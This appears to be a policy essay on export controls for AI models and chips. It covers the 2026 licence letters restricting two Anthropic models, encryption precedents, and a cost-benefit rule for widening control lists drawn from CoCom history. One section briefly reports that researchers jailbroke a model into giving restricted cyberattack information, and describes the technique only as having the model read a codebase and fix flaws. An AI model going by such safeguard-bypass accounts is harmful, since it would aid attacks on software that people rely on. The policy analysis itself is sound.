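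### The control on closed weights

Entry 4E091, the January 2025 control on AI models, covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The legal site JD Supra describes a worldwide licence requirement for models with closed weights. BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad, if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips made with American technology.

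The control had large exemptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The control did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, assuming that each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. The 750 chips that a data centre may devote to restricted customers under the November 2026 rule would need more than ten years.

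The number of operations is a fairly objective test, since a developer can calculate it from the training run, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation, a thirtieth of the threshold, and competed with much costlier American models when it came out. Distillation makes the test even less reliable, because the copying model gains abilities without repeating all the training that produced them.

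Officials never enforced the control, so there is no record of how it would have worked. When BIS removed the entry in November 2026, the foreign direct product rule for weights ended too, as Holland & Knight notes.

### The letters of June 2026

In June 2026 the entry was still formally in the regulations, but when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models that month, it used an is-informed letter instead.

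Anthropic launched Mythos in April for selected companies to use in finding and repairing security flaws. It released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the public in the second week of June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) brings together media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable on Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from it. Methods of bypassing a model's safeguards like this are called jailbreaks.

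The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time the next day. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow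 technique that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that officials imposed the controls partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls with the company.

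#### How the restrictions ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed part of the order on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply that model to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter gave no exemptions for Fable.

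The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, so officials evidently didn't always need an order to delay a release.

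#### Whether access is an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about those users, but finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreign person.

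*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on access to it. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users of Fable never received them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. An answer could arguably count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a restricted item, for example a hacking tool. That theory would cover particular answers. It could justify a ban on all access only if the safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

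To restrict access itself, Commerce had to treat using the model as a "release" of it, which was hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds distillation a weak argument for the government's position, even though a user who collects enough answers can reproduce some of the model's abilities. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

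The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had let people use Fable widely without giving them the model itself. If providing access doesn't count as releasing a model, it presumably doesn't count as publishing one either.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, before the court had ruled on whether the government had the power to impose them.

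#### What can be inferred from the case

The government showed that it could stop the use of a hosted model within hours, without a control-list entry, but not that it could cut off only the users it was worried about. American hospitals and banks lost access to the models along with any Chinese hackers, which is a very serious drawback for a control aimed at foreigners.

The case is weak evidence about how governments respond to covert procurement, because the reported trigger was a flaw in the safeguards. A jailbreak can make a lawful customer dangerous, which a list of forbidden buyers doesn't address. If Albergotti's source was right, suspected covert access was a second reason, but nobody has published enough to show what a narrower control would have needed to block.

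It also isn't clear how much the shutdown hindered attackers. Nineteen days without the models may have been valuable if Sacks was right that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, but attackers lost very little if competitors' models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said. A writer for CEPA, a Washington think tank, takes the second view and calls the ban irrelevant, arguing that the underlying problem is exploitable flaws in commercial software.

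### Encryption and the limits of software controls

People who doubt that governments can control models often point to encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

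Stronger software had left the country long before that. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. The government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls in 1996 and lifted most restrictions on retail products in 2000.

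The controls did have some effect, but mostly on people they were not meant to target. Many ordinary users abroad received browsers with weak encryption, while anyone trying to hide their communications could download PGP. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit.

PGP is a good precedent for weights that a developer has published, but a poor one for closed weights. It was a small program based on public mathematics, and ran on a home computer. A large model takes thousands of chips to train and a costly server to run, so a government that loses control of the software may still control the hardware. The encryption controls also tried to stop people from sharing something they wanted to give away. Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, so their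 interests are much closer to the government's.

Open-weight models are the more serious objection. Moonshot, a Chinese company, scheduled the full release of Kimi K3's weights for July 2026, and no American licence requirement can take the weights away from it. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model that month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

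In another test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so paying customers would normally get less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

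These results suggest that a buyer denied closed models is still at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage may not last. The value of the control is the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, which Woodward and Rogoyski judge to be narrowing. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. They are probably right that controls cannot stop the spread over several years. But a control that kept a new hacking ability out of reach for six months could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their software.

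### The case for controlling hosted access

Hosted access avoids the main weakness of the encryption controls, because the developer never hands over a copy of the model. The developer can set limits for each customer, investigate suspicious questions and stop the service if a customer turns out to have lied. A government that regulates access also deals with only a few developers, which already keep most of the records an investigator would want.

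The main difficulty is identifying the customer. The June order depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. A developer could instead use company records to apply the headquarters test from BIS's November rule to business customers, though false accounts and front companies would still get through. It could ask for stronger proof of identity only from customers who want the riskiest abilities or who send millions of questions. This would make distillation more expensive without affecting most users.

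Frequent use of such a control could also weaken it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the June shutdown a "wake-up call" about depending on foreign technology. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. If foreign customers follow that advice, a future American order will affect fewer of them, and some will have moved to Chinese models that no American developer can monitor.

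### Model controls now in force

Since 19 November 2026, the American control list has had no entry for the weights of AI models, open or closed. The licence requirements for Fable and Mythos ended in June. The November rule affects models only through the chips that train or run them. When it appeared, the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on remote use, had passed only the House.

The general rules on forbidden users and uses remain. Under them, a developer would probably need a licence to knowingly send unpublished weights to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, even without an entry for weights. Whether the same rules cover access to a hosted model is as uncertain as it was in June.

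The government can also send another is-informed letter. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, but the executive order of 2 June provided only for voluntary cooperation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry with technical limits that every developer could read, using a category it keeps for newly controlled items. Until BIS does something like this, developers can't look up how capable a model has to be before the government will restrict it.

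## When a discovery justifies a wider list

When officials discover that a buyer has got around export controls, the case for adding items to the control list depends on four premises:

1. The evasion is large enough to matter.
2. It depends on items that are not on the list.
3. Listing those items costs the evader more than substitutes give back.
4. The cost to lawful trade and to cooperation among suppliers is smaller than the gain.

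If any of these is false, officials should leave the list alone, though they may still have good reason to change something else.

CoCom, the Cold War embargo regime, provides a long record for testing the premises. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. It resembles the chip controls more closely than the nuclear regimes do, because its main target was a rival superpower and its lists covered commercial products such as computers. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw from it the discouraging lesson that control lists grow, enforcement weakens and partners defect.

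### How much evasion is enough

A few discovered cases can't establish how much evasion there is, because nobody knows how likely evasion is to be detected. This is a serious objection to revising controls because of one dramatic arrest. But officials can justify a new control without knowing the exact total if they have good reason to think there is enough evasion to make the control worthwhile. Sometimes even the lowest plausible estimate is enough.

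How much evasion matters also depends on what the buyer can get lawfully. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, when they were stockpiling the A800 and H800, and that about $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China during the second Trump administration. The figures cover different periods, and the second includes only what journalists found. Still, a government that allows large lawful sales gains little by stopping a few thousand smuggled chips of similar quality.

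A single large shipment of smuggled chips can matter. The order for about 2,400 H100s that The Information traced was larger than the cluster of 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek reported training V3. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that counting smuggled chips overstates their value to the buyer, because they arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties, while training a large model takes many matching chips running steadily for weeks. That is plausible when the chips come from small traders.

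### Dependence on an unlisted item

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them much quieter and harder to track. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the Soviet Union the computer-controlled milling equipment that shaped the propellers.

CoCom's lists already covered this equipment. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as an older, uncontrolled model, and Norway's trade ministry recorded the country's share of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. A longer list would not have helped in this case, or when the Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet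 missiles.

Much of the Soviet Union's other Western technology came through espionage. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA attributed about three quarters of the militarily significant items to Soviet intelligence services, which worked outside the export licensing system. Most of the discovered chip-smuggling cases also appear to have bypassed licensing, since the chips were already on the control list.

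However, a buyer that has obtained a listed item may need unlisted goods or services to use it. The suppliers of the milling equipment were still updating and adjusting its software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. Chinese chipmakers now need maintenance for the older lithography machines they stockpiled after the United States announced controls and before its partners did. American officials have therefore asked the Dutch company ASML, which makes many of these machines, to stop servicing them in China, although that would break its contracts. The chipmakers bought these machines lawfully, but the same reasoning applies to smuggled ones.

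The method of evasion must also depend on obtaining the unlisted item. A control on separately sold high-bandwidth memory does nothing about smuggled H100s, which arrive with that memory already inside the package. But the same control can be very effective against Huawei's use of TSMC's silicon, because Huawei could not make a working AI processor from it without adding memory.

Technical evidence can sometimes show what kind of chips a buyer used. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the published training code for Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that only newer Nvidia chips support, and a method of sharing memory that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. It also turned on InfiniBand, a fast network connection.

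The chips were H20s, which Tencent could lawfully buy. If investigators found the same code on a smuggled cluster, they would know that its owner used InfiniBand equipment, but not that the owner needed it, because engineers can also connect such chips with Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard. Finding an item in every discovered case is therefore weak evidence that listing it would stop anyone.

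### Substitutes and better software

The technology analyst James Lewis argues in *H200* that American officials have underestimated foreign substitutes for decades. When the United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and some small American suppliers left the business. Turkey could not buy American drones, so it developed its own and now exports them. In the 1990s the United States limited the performance of the computer chips it exported, and buyers got around the limits by combining several weaker chips. CSIS made the same criticism of the October 2022 chip rule.

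Substitutes appeared in all these examples, but export controls may not have been the only reason. Europe might have wanted its own satellite industry anyway. Turkey is an American ally, so the drone case is better evidence of the drawbacks of refusing a friendly customer than of a rival's ability to evade controls. The weaker-chip case is the most relevant, because the controls were aimed at China and the substitute was available almost at once.

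Better software can also make up for weaker hardware. Gupta and colleagues describe how Tencent used a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into specialised parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Tencent also trained with lower-precision numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster, and split the model across many chips in a way that reduced the time they spent waiting for one another.

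The paper puts the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance. That can't be right for raw computing power. The American rule limits total processing performance (TPP) to 4,800, so the H20 must have less than a third of the H100's score of about 16,000. Tencent therefore overcame a bigger handicap than the paper claims, whether with better software, more chips or both.

But companies with better chips can use the same software. If a new method doubles the speed of training on both an H20 and an H100, the H100's owner is still just as far ahead. How much this objection matters depends on the control's aim. Software gains can defeat a control meant to keep a buyer below a fixed level of capability, such as being able to build a dangerous hacking tool, but they do much less damage to one meant to keep a rival's computing industry behind.

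FDD also replies more broadly that controls don't have to be leak-proof to work. A Chinese company that uses weaker chips needs more of them, along with more electricity and larger data centres, to get the same result. Lewis accepts that controls make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but doubts that the effect is large enough to justify the damage to American industry. The two sides mostly disagree about how large the effect is, and neither measures it.

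The effect of a control also changes over time, as the buyer finds or develops alternatives. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. FDD replies that China began its drive for self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, years before the American controls. According to Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, China's national chip funds grew from about $20 billion in 2014 to about $27 billion in 2019 and $40 billion in a later round. These figures are compatible with both views, since the investment began before the American controls but may well have grown because of them.

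Suppose 12,000 diversions a year depend on an unlisted item, and that after officials list it, substitutes allow 20% of those diversions to continue in the first year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. The listing prevents 9,600 diversions in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 2,400 in the third. More than half of the three-year benefit comes in the first year, so there is a case for listing such an item quickly and reviewing the listing soon afterward.

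### CoCom and the costs of widening

CoCom's members wanted a selective embargo that left most trade alone. Lind and Mastanduno identify three pressures against this, including the difficulty of separating military from civilian technology. In 1976 an American advisory report recommended focusing controls on design and manufacturing knowledge rather than on products. It even argued for controls on widely used computers, on the grounds that the computers would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to develop advanced technology. The Pentagon then compiled a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, and American officials pressed their partners to adopt wider controls too.

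The other two pressures were political. Presidents used export controls to punish Soviet conduct that had little to do with the goods, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised cases in which Western trade had helped the Soviet army, so officials had more to fear from removing an item from the list than from keeping it. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

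All three pressures exist today. China's military-civil fusion policy makes almost any advanced company look like a possible military supplier. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, BIS added six Chinese aerospace organisations to the Entity List. Politicians of both parties compete to appear tough on China. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that limiting the size of the controls was a daily fight.

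#### Did longer lists weaken enforcement?

CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its embargo was narrow. In the 1970s its members asked for thousands of exceptions a year to sell controlled goods, and some ignored the rules altogether. Toshiba refused Soviet requests for milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. France later defended its sales partly by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits.

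This sequence is weaker evidence that long lists are dangerous than it first appears. The surge in exceptions came during détente, when governments wanted more trade with the Soviet Union, and mostly before the United States pushed for broader controls in the late 1970s and 1980s. The United States also asked for exceptions. Détente and a large Soviet espionage effort probably explain much of the decline. A longer list could still plausibly have made matters worse, because each added item gives some exporter a reason to ask for an exception.

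The evidence that overreach damaged relations between the partners is clearer. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also applied to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts.

Historians disagree about how much CoCom's export controls achieved. Using documents from a source inside the KGB's technology branch, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so its estimate warrants some caution, but even the shorter lead was substantial. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked, for practical purposes, despite poor enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno give more of the credit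 to the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it acquired.

Some of Galeev and Sastry's own evidence supports the second explanation. Soviet organisations often bid against one another, so a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee might all try to get the same IBM computer. China makes much better use of what it buys. That increases the harm from each diverted chip, and therefore the benefit of preventing a diversion, but it also means China will find substitutes sooner.

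#### What widening costs now

Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These governments have more to lose from a longer list than CoCom members did, and most feel less threatened by China than CoCom members felt by the Warsaw Pact. According to a former American official, the Netherlands agreed to restrict chipmaking technology only "under significant duress".

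China can also retaliate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. An estimate of the rule's harm that counted only lost sales to listed companies' subsidiaries would have missed those restrictions, which apparently decided whether the rule stayed in force.

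Lost sales can be large too. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge because of new controls on the H20. American chip companies spend nearly 19% of their revenue on research and development, so Steinfeld worries that lost revenue now could mean a smaller technological lead later. Export restrictions may also have hurt the American satellite industry, whose share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to restrictions that encouraged foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts.

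Estimates of what American chip companies would lose if completely cut off from China range from about $83 billion to $1 trillion, so the cost of a control can apparently be as uncertain as the amount of smuggling.

Supporters of wider controls can fairly reply that adding one component to a list is far from a complete cut-off. American chip sales to China kept rising for some time after controls began, and FDD points to Nvidia's market value of about $4 trillion in 2025 as a sign that controls were not holding American suppliers back. This is a good answer to the most alarming forecasts, but it is less reassuring about small suppliers, whose losses would hardly show in the industry's total.

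### A rule for deciding

The four premises can be combined into a rough rule. Officials should widen the list if

V × N × u × (1 − s) > C

where

- N is the number of items diverted in a year;
- u is the share of those diversions that depends on the item officials want to list;
- s is the share of these dependent diversions that would continue with substitutes;
- V is the value, in dollars, of preventing one diversion; and
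- C is the full yearly cost of the listing, including lost trade, licensing work, friction with partners and likely retaliation.

Suppose N is 40,000 chips, u is 0.3 and s is 0.5. Then 12,000 diversions depend on the new item, and listing it prevents 6,000 of them. If N is 200,000 instead, the listing prevents 30,000.

V is hard to estimate because it depends on what a buyer would have done with the chip. Officials can instead calculate how large V must be to justify the listing by dividing the listing's cost by the number of diversions it prevents. If the listing costs $600 million a year and prevents 6,000 diversions, it is worthwhile only if preventing each one is worth more than $100,000 to the country. If it prevents 30,000, that threshold falls to $20,000. People who disagree about V may still agree on whether it is above the threshold.

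The public argument about smuggling is mostly about N, but a mistake about either of the other two quantities can matter just as much.

| Chips diverted (N) | Share that depends on the new item (u) | Share replaced by substitutes (s) | Diversions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 6,000 |

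Smuggling is five times as high in the third row as in the first, but the item is only a fifth as important, so listing it achieves no more. In the last row, better substitutes have the same effect.

A mistake of that size about u is easy to make. If investigators know of ten cases and the smugglers used the item in three, the best estimate is 0.3. But even if the ten were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.65. With 40,000 diversions and half replaced by substitutes, the listing could prevent anything from about 1,300 to 13,000. That is about a tenfold range, whereas raising N from 40,000 to 200,000 multiplies the result by only five. The real uncertainty is greater still, because discovered cases aren't a random sample.

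Items that every smuggler uses also tend to be easy to replace. Every data centre needs power cables, so u for cables is close to 1. But almost anyone can supply them, so s is also close to 1 and a control would achieve almost nothing. The best candidates for control are items that many buyers need but few companies can supply. Maintenance of advanced lithography machines is probably one.

Smugglers can also smuggle the newly listed item, so the rule gives the right answer only if s includes illegal supplies as well as lawful alternatives. Smuggling weakens the case for listing small, cheap parts, which are easier to hide than a server. A government with poor enforcement should also expect less from every addition to its list.

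The rule leaves out the value of the records that licensing produces. Officials could count that value separately, but they should then ask whether a reporting requirement would produce the same records at lower cost.

### Alternatives to a longer list

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all or other end-use rule | The item has many harmless uses | Buyers can deceive the seller |
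| Is-informed letter | A few known companies supply the item | Other suppliers can go on selling |
| Temporary listing with a review date | The item matters now but substitutes are likely | Officials may renew it without a proper review |
| Stronger enforcement | The item is already on the list | It does nothing about lawful workarounds |
| Removal of obsolete items | Substitutes are now easy to get | Politicians may call it a concession |

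#### Catch-all rules

A catch-all usually burdens trade less than a listing because ordinary sales can continue without a licence. It also prevents fewer diversions, since some sellers believe the buyer's cover story. Suppose a listing would prevent 6,000 diversions, but sellers would recognise only a quarter of those orders as suspicious. A catch-all would then prevent 1,500. The listing is better only if preventing the other 4,500 outweighs the extra burden on trade.

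BIS's November 2026 rule requires sellers to ask about a data centre's customers, which is meant to make them recognise more of these orders. This makes deliberate ignorance harder but gives honest companies more work. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data centre outside the United States, even in an allied country. So avoiding a longer list may save less work than it seems to.

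According to the National Law Review, the November rule also lets BIS tell a particular party that specified items pose an unacceptable risk of restricted use. The seller then needs a licence even if it had no suspicion. This combination makes sense when officials have intelligence that the seller lacks.

#### Letters and temporary listings

Letters are most useful in the first days after a discovery. Two letters can achieve most of what a listing would if two companies supply nearly all of an item, but if fifty companies make it, letters mainly move orders from the recipients to their competitors.

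A temporary listing treats all suppliers alike, and BIS can impose one quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first, as Steinfeld explains. As a result, nobody outside the government gets a chance to point out an available substitute or an overlooked industry before the control takes effect, but a review date gives them that chance later.

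The Affiliates Rule shows why a deadline isn't enough. Crowell & Moring report that when the rule's one-year suspension ran out, BIS extended the suspension by two months without considering the public comments on the rule. The extension matched the length of the trade truce with China. The deadline made officials decide, but their decision evidently didn't depend on whether the rule would prevent evasion. A temporary listing would work better if it lapsed automatically unless BIS published evidence that buyers still depended on the item and had not found a substitute. Seizures, prices on the illegal market and licence applications could provide such evidence.

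#### Enforcement

Better enforcement was the obvious response to the Toshiba affair, because the milling equipment was already on the control list. The United States punished the two suppliers with trade sanctions. But according to Lewis, it also tightened its controls on machine tools, which drove American toolmakers out of business. He probably blames the controls too much. By 1986, Japanese competition was already hurting these companies so badly that the Reagan administration negotiated limits on Japanese machine-tool exports. Still, it was odd to tighten restrictions on American companies in response to a crime committed by a Japanese company and a Norwegian one.

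Enforcement can also be cheap compared with a wider control. Nvidia's expected charge for the H20 was 100 times what BIS spent on export enforcement in 2024. A company's loss and a government's budget aren't directly comparable, and more money wouldn't guarantee good investigators. But when a discovery involves an item that is already listed, officials who want to add another entry before paying for more inspections should have to explain why. Galeev and Sastry favour a register of AI chips for a similar reason. CoCom often failed because nobody could track controlled goods after they left the factory.

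#### Removing items

The decision rule also applies to items already on the list. If substitutes have become common, or buyers no longer need an item, the benefit of controlling it may no longer justify the burden. Removing it would give licensing officials more time for items that still need controls.

Performance thresholds need this kind of review most, because ordinary products eventually reach them. BIS's October 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP made sense for data-centre chips, but it also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia responded with a slightly weaker version for China, where the gaming hardware market is worth about $33 billion a year.

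American policy has made such removals less likely. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States would try to keep as large a lead as possible, instead of staying only a little ahead as before. Officials used to be able to relax a control once a technology became widely available. Now they can always argue that an old chip still helps a rival, which may be true but doesn't show that controlling it does more good than harm.

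In November 2026, BIS removed one entry, the control on model weights, along with several licence exceptions connected with the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials had never enforced that rule, so its removal is poor evidence of whether they would give up a control that was affecting trade.

### Revealing how the evasion was found

Smugglers can learn from a prompt revision how investigators found them. If an informant reports that a network uses an unusual type of server part, and BIS adds exactly that part to the control list a week later, the network will change its methods and may work out who talked. The same problem would have arisen if CoCom had suddenly listed every item in the documents from inside the KGB.

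Officials must therefore weigh the diversions a quick listing would prevent against those the source could help them find. If a listing would prevent 6,000 diversions a year, waiting three months would allow about 1,500. The delay is worthwhile if the source is likely to help investigators stop more than that, but not if officials only hope to learn something useful. Their estimate should also account for the chance that smugglers will change their methods anyway.

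An is-informed letter reveals less than a published rule, but it may not stay secret for long. Nvidia disclosed the H20 restrictions in a filing to investors before BIS published any rule. A publicly traded company may have to announce a large loss even if the government would prefer silence.

Secrecy matters much less once a method is public. The National Law Review describes BIS's November 2026 rules as a nearly immediate response to the allegations against Megaspeed. By then newspapers had reported the allegations in detail, and Chinese companies' use of rented chips had been public for years. Publishing the rule sooner would have revealed little to smugglers that was not already public.

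If officials still have a source to protect, they can include the item in a larger scheduled revision or describe the control in general terms, as Britain did with inverters in 1978. But exporters and other governments then have less reason to believe the control is necessary. Sweden wanted more specific information before it would act against Pakistan's purchases, and a government that hides its evidence to protect a source should expect some of its partners to ask for more detail too.
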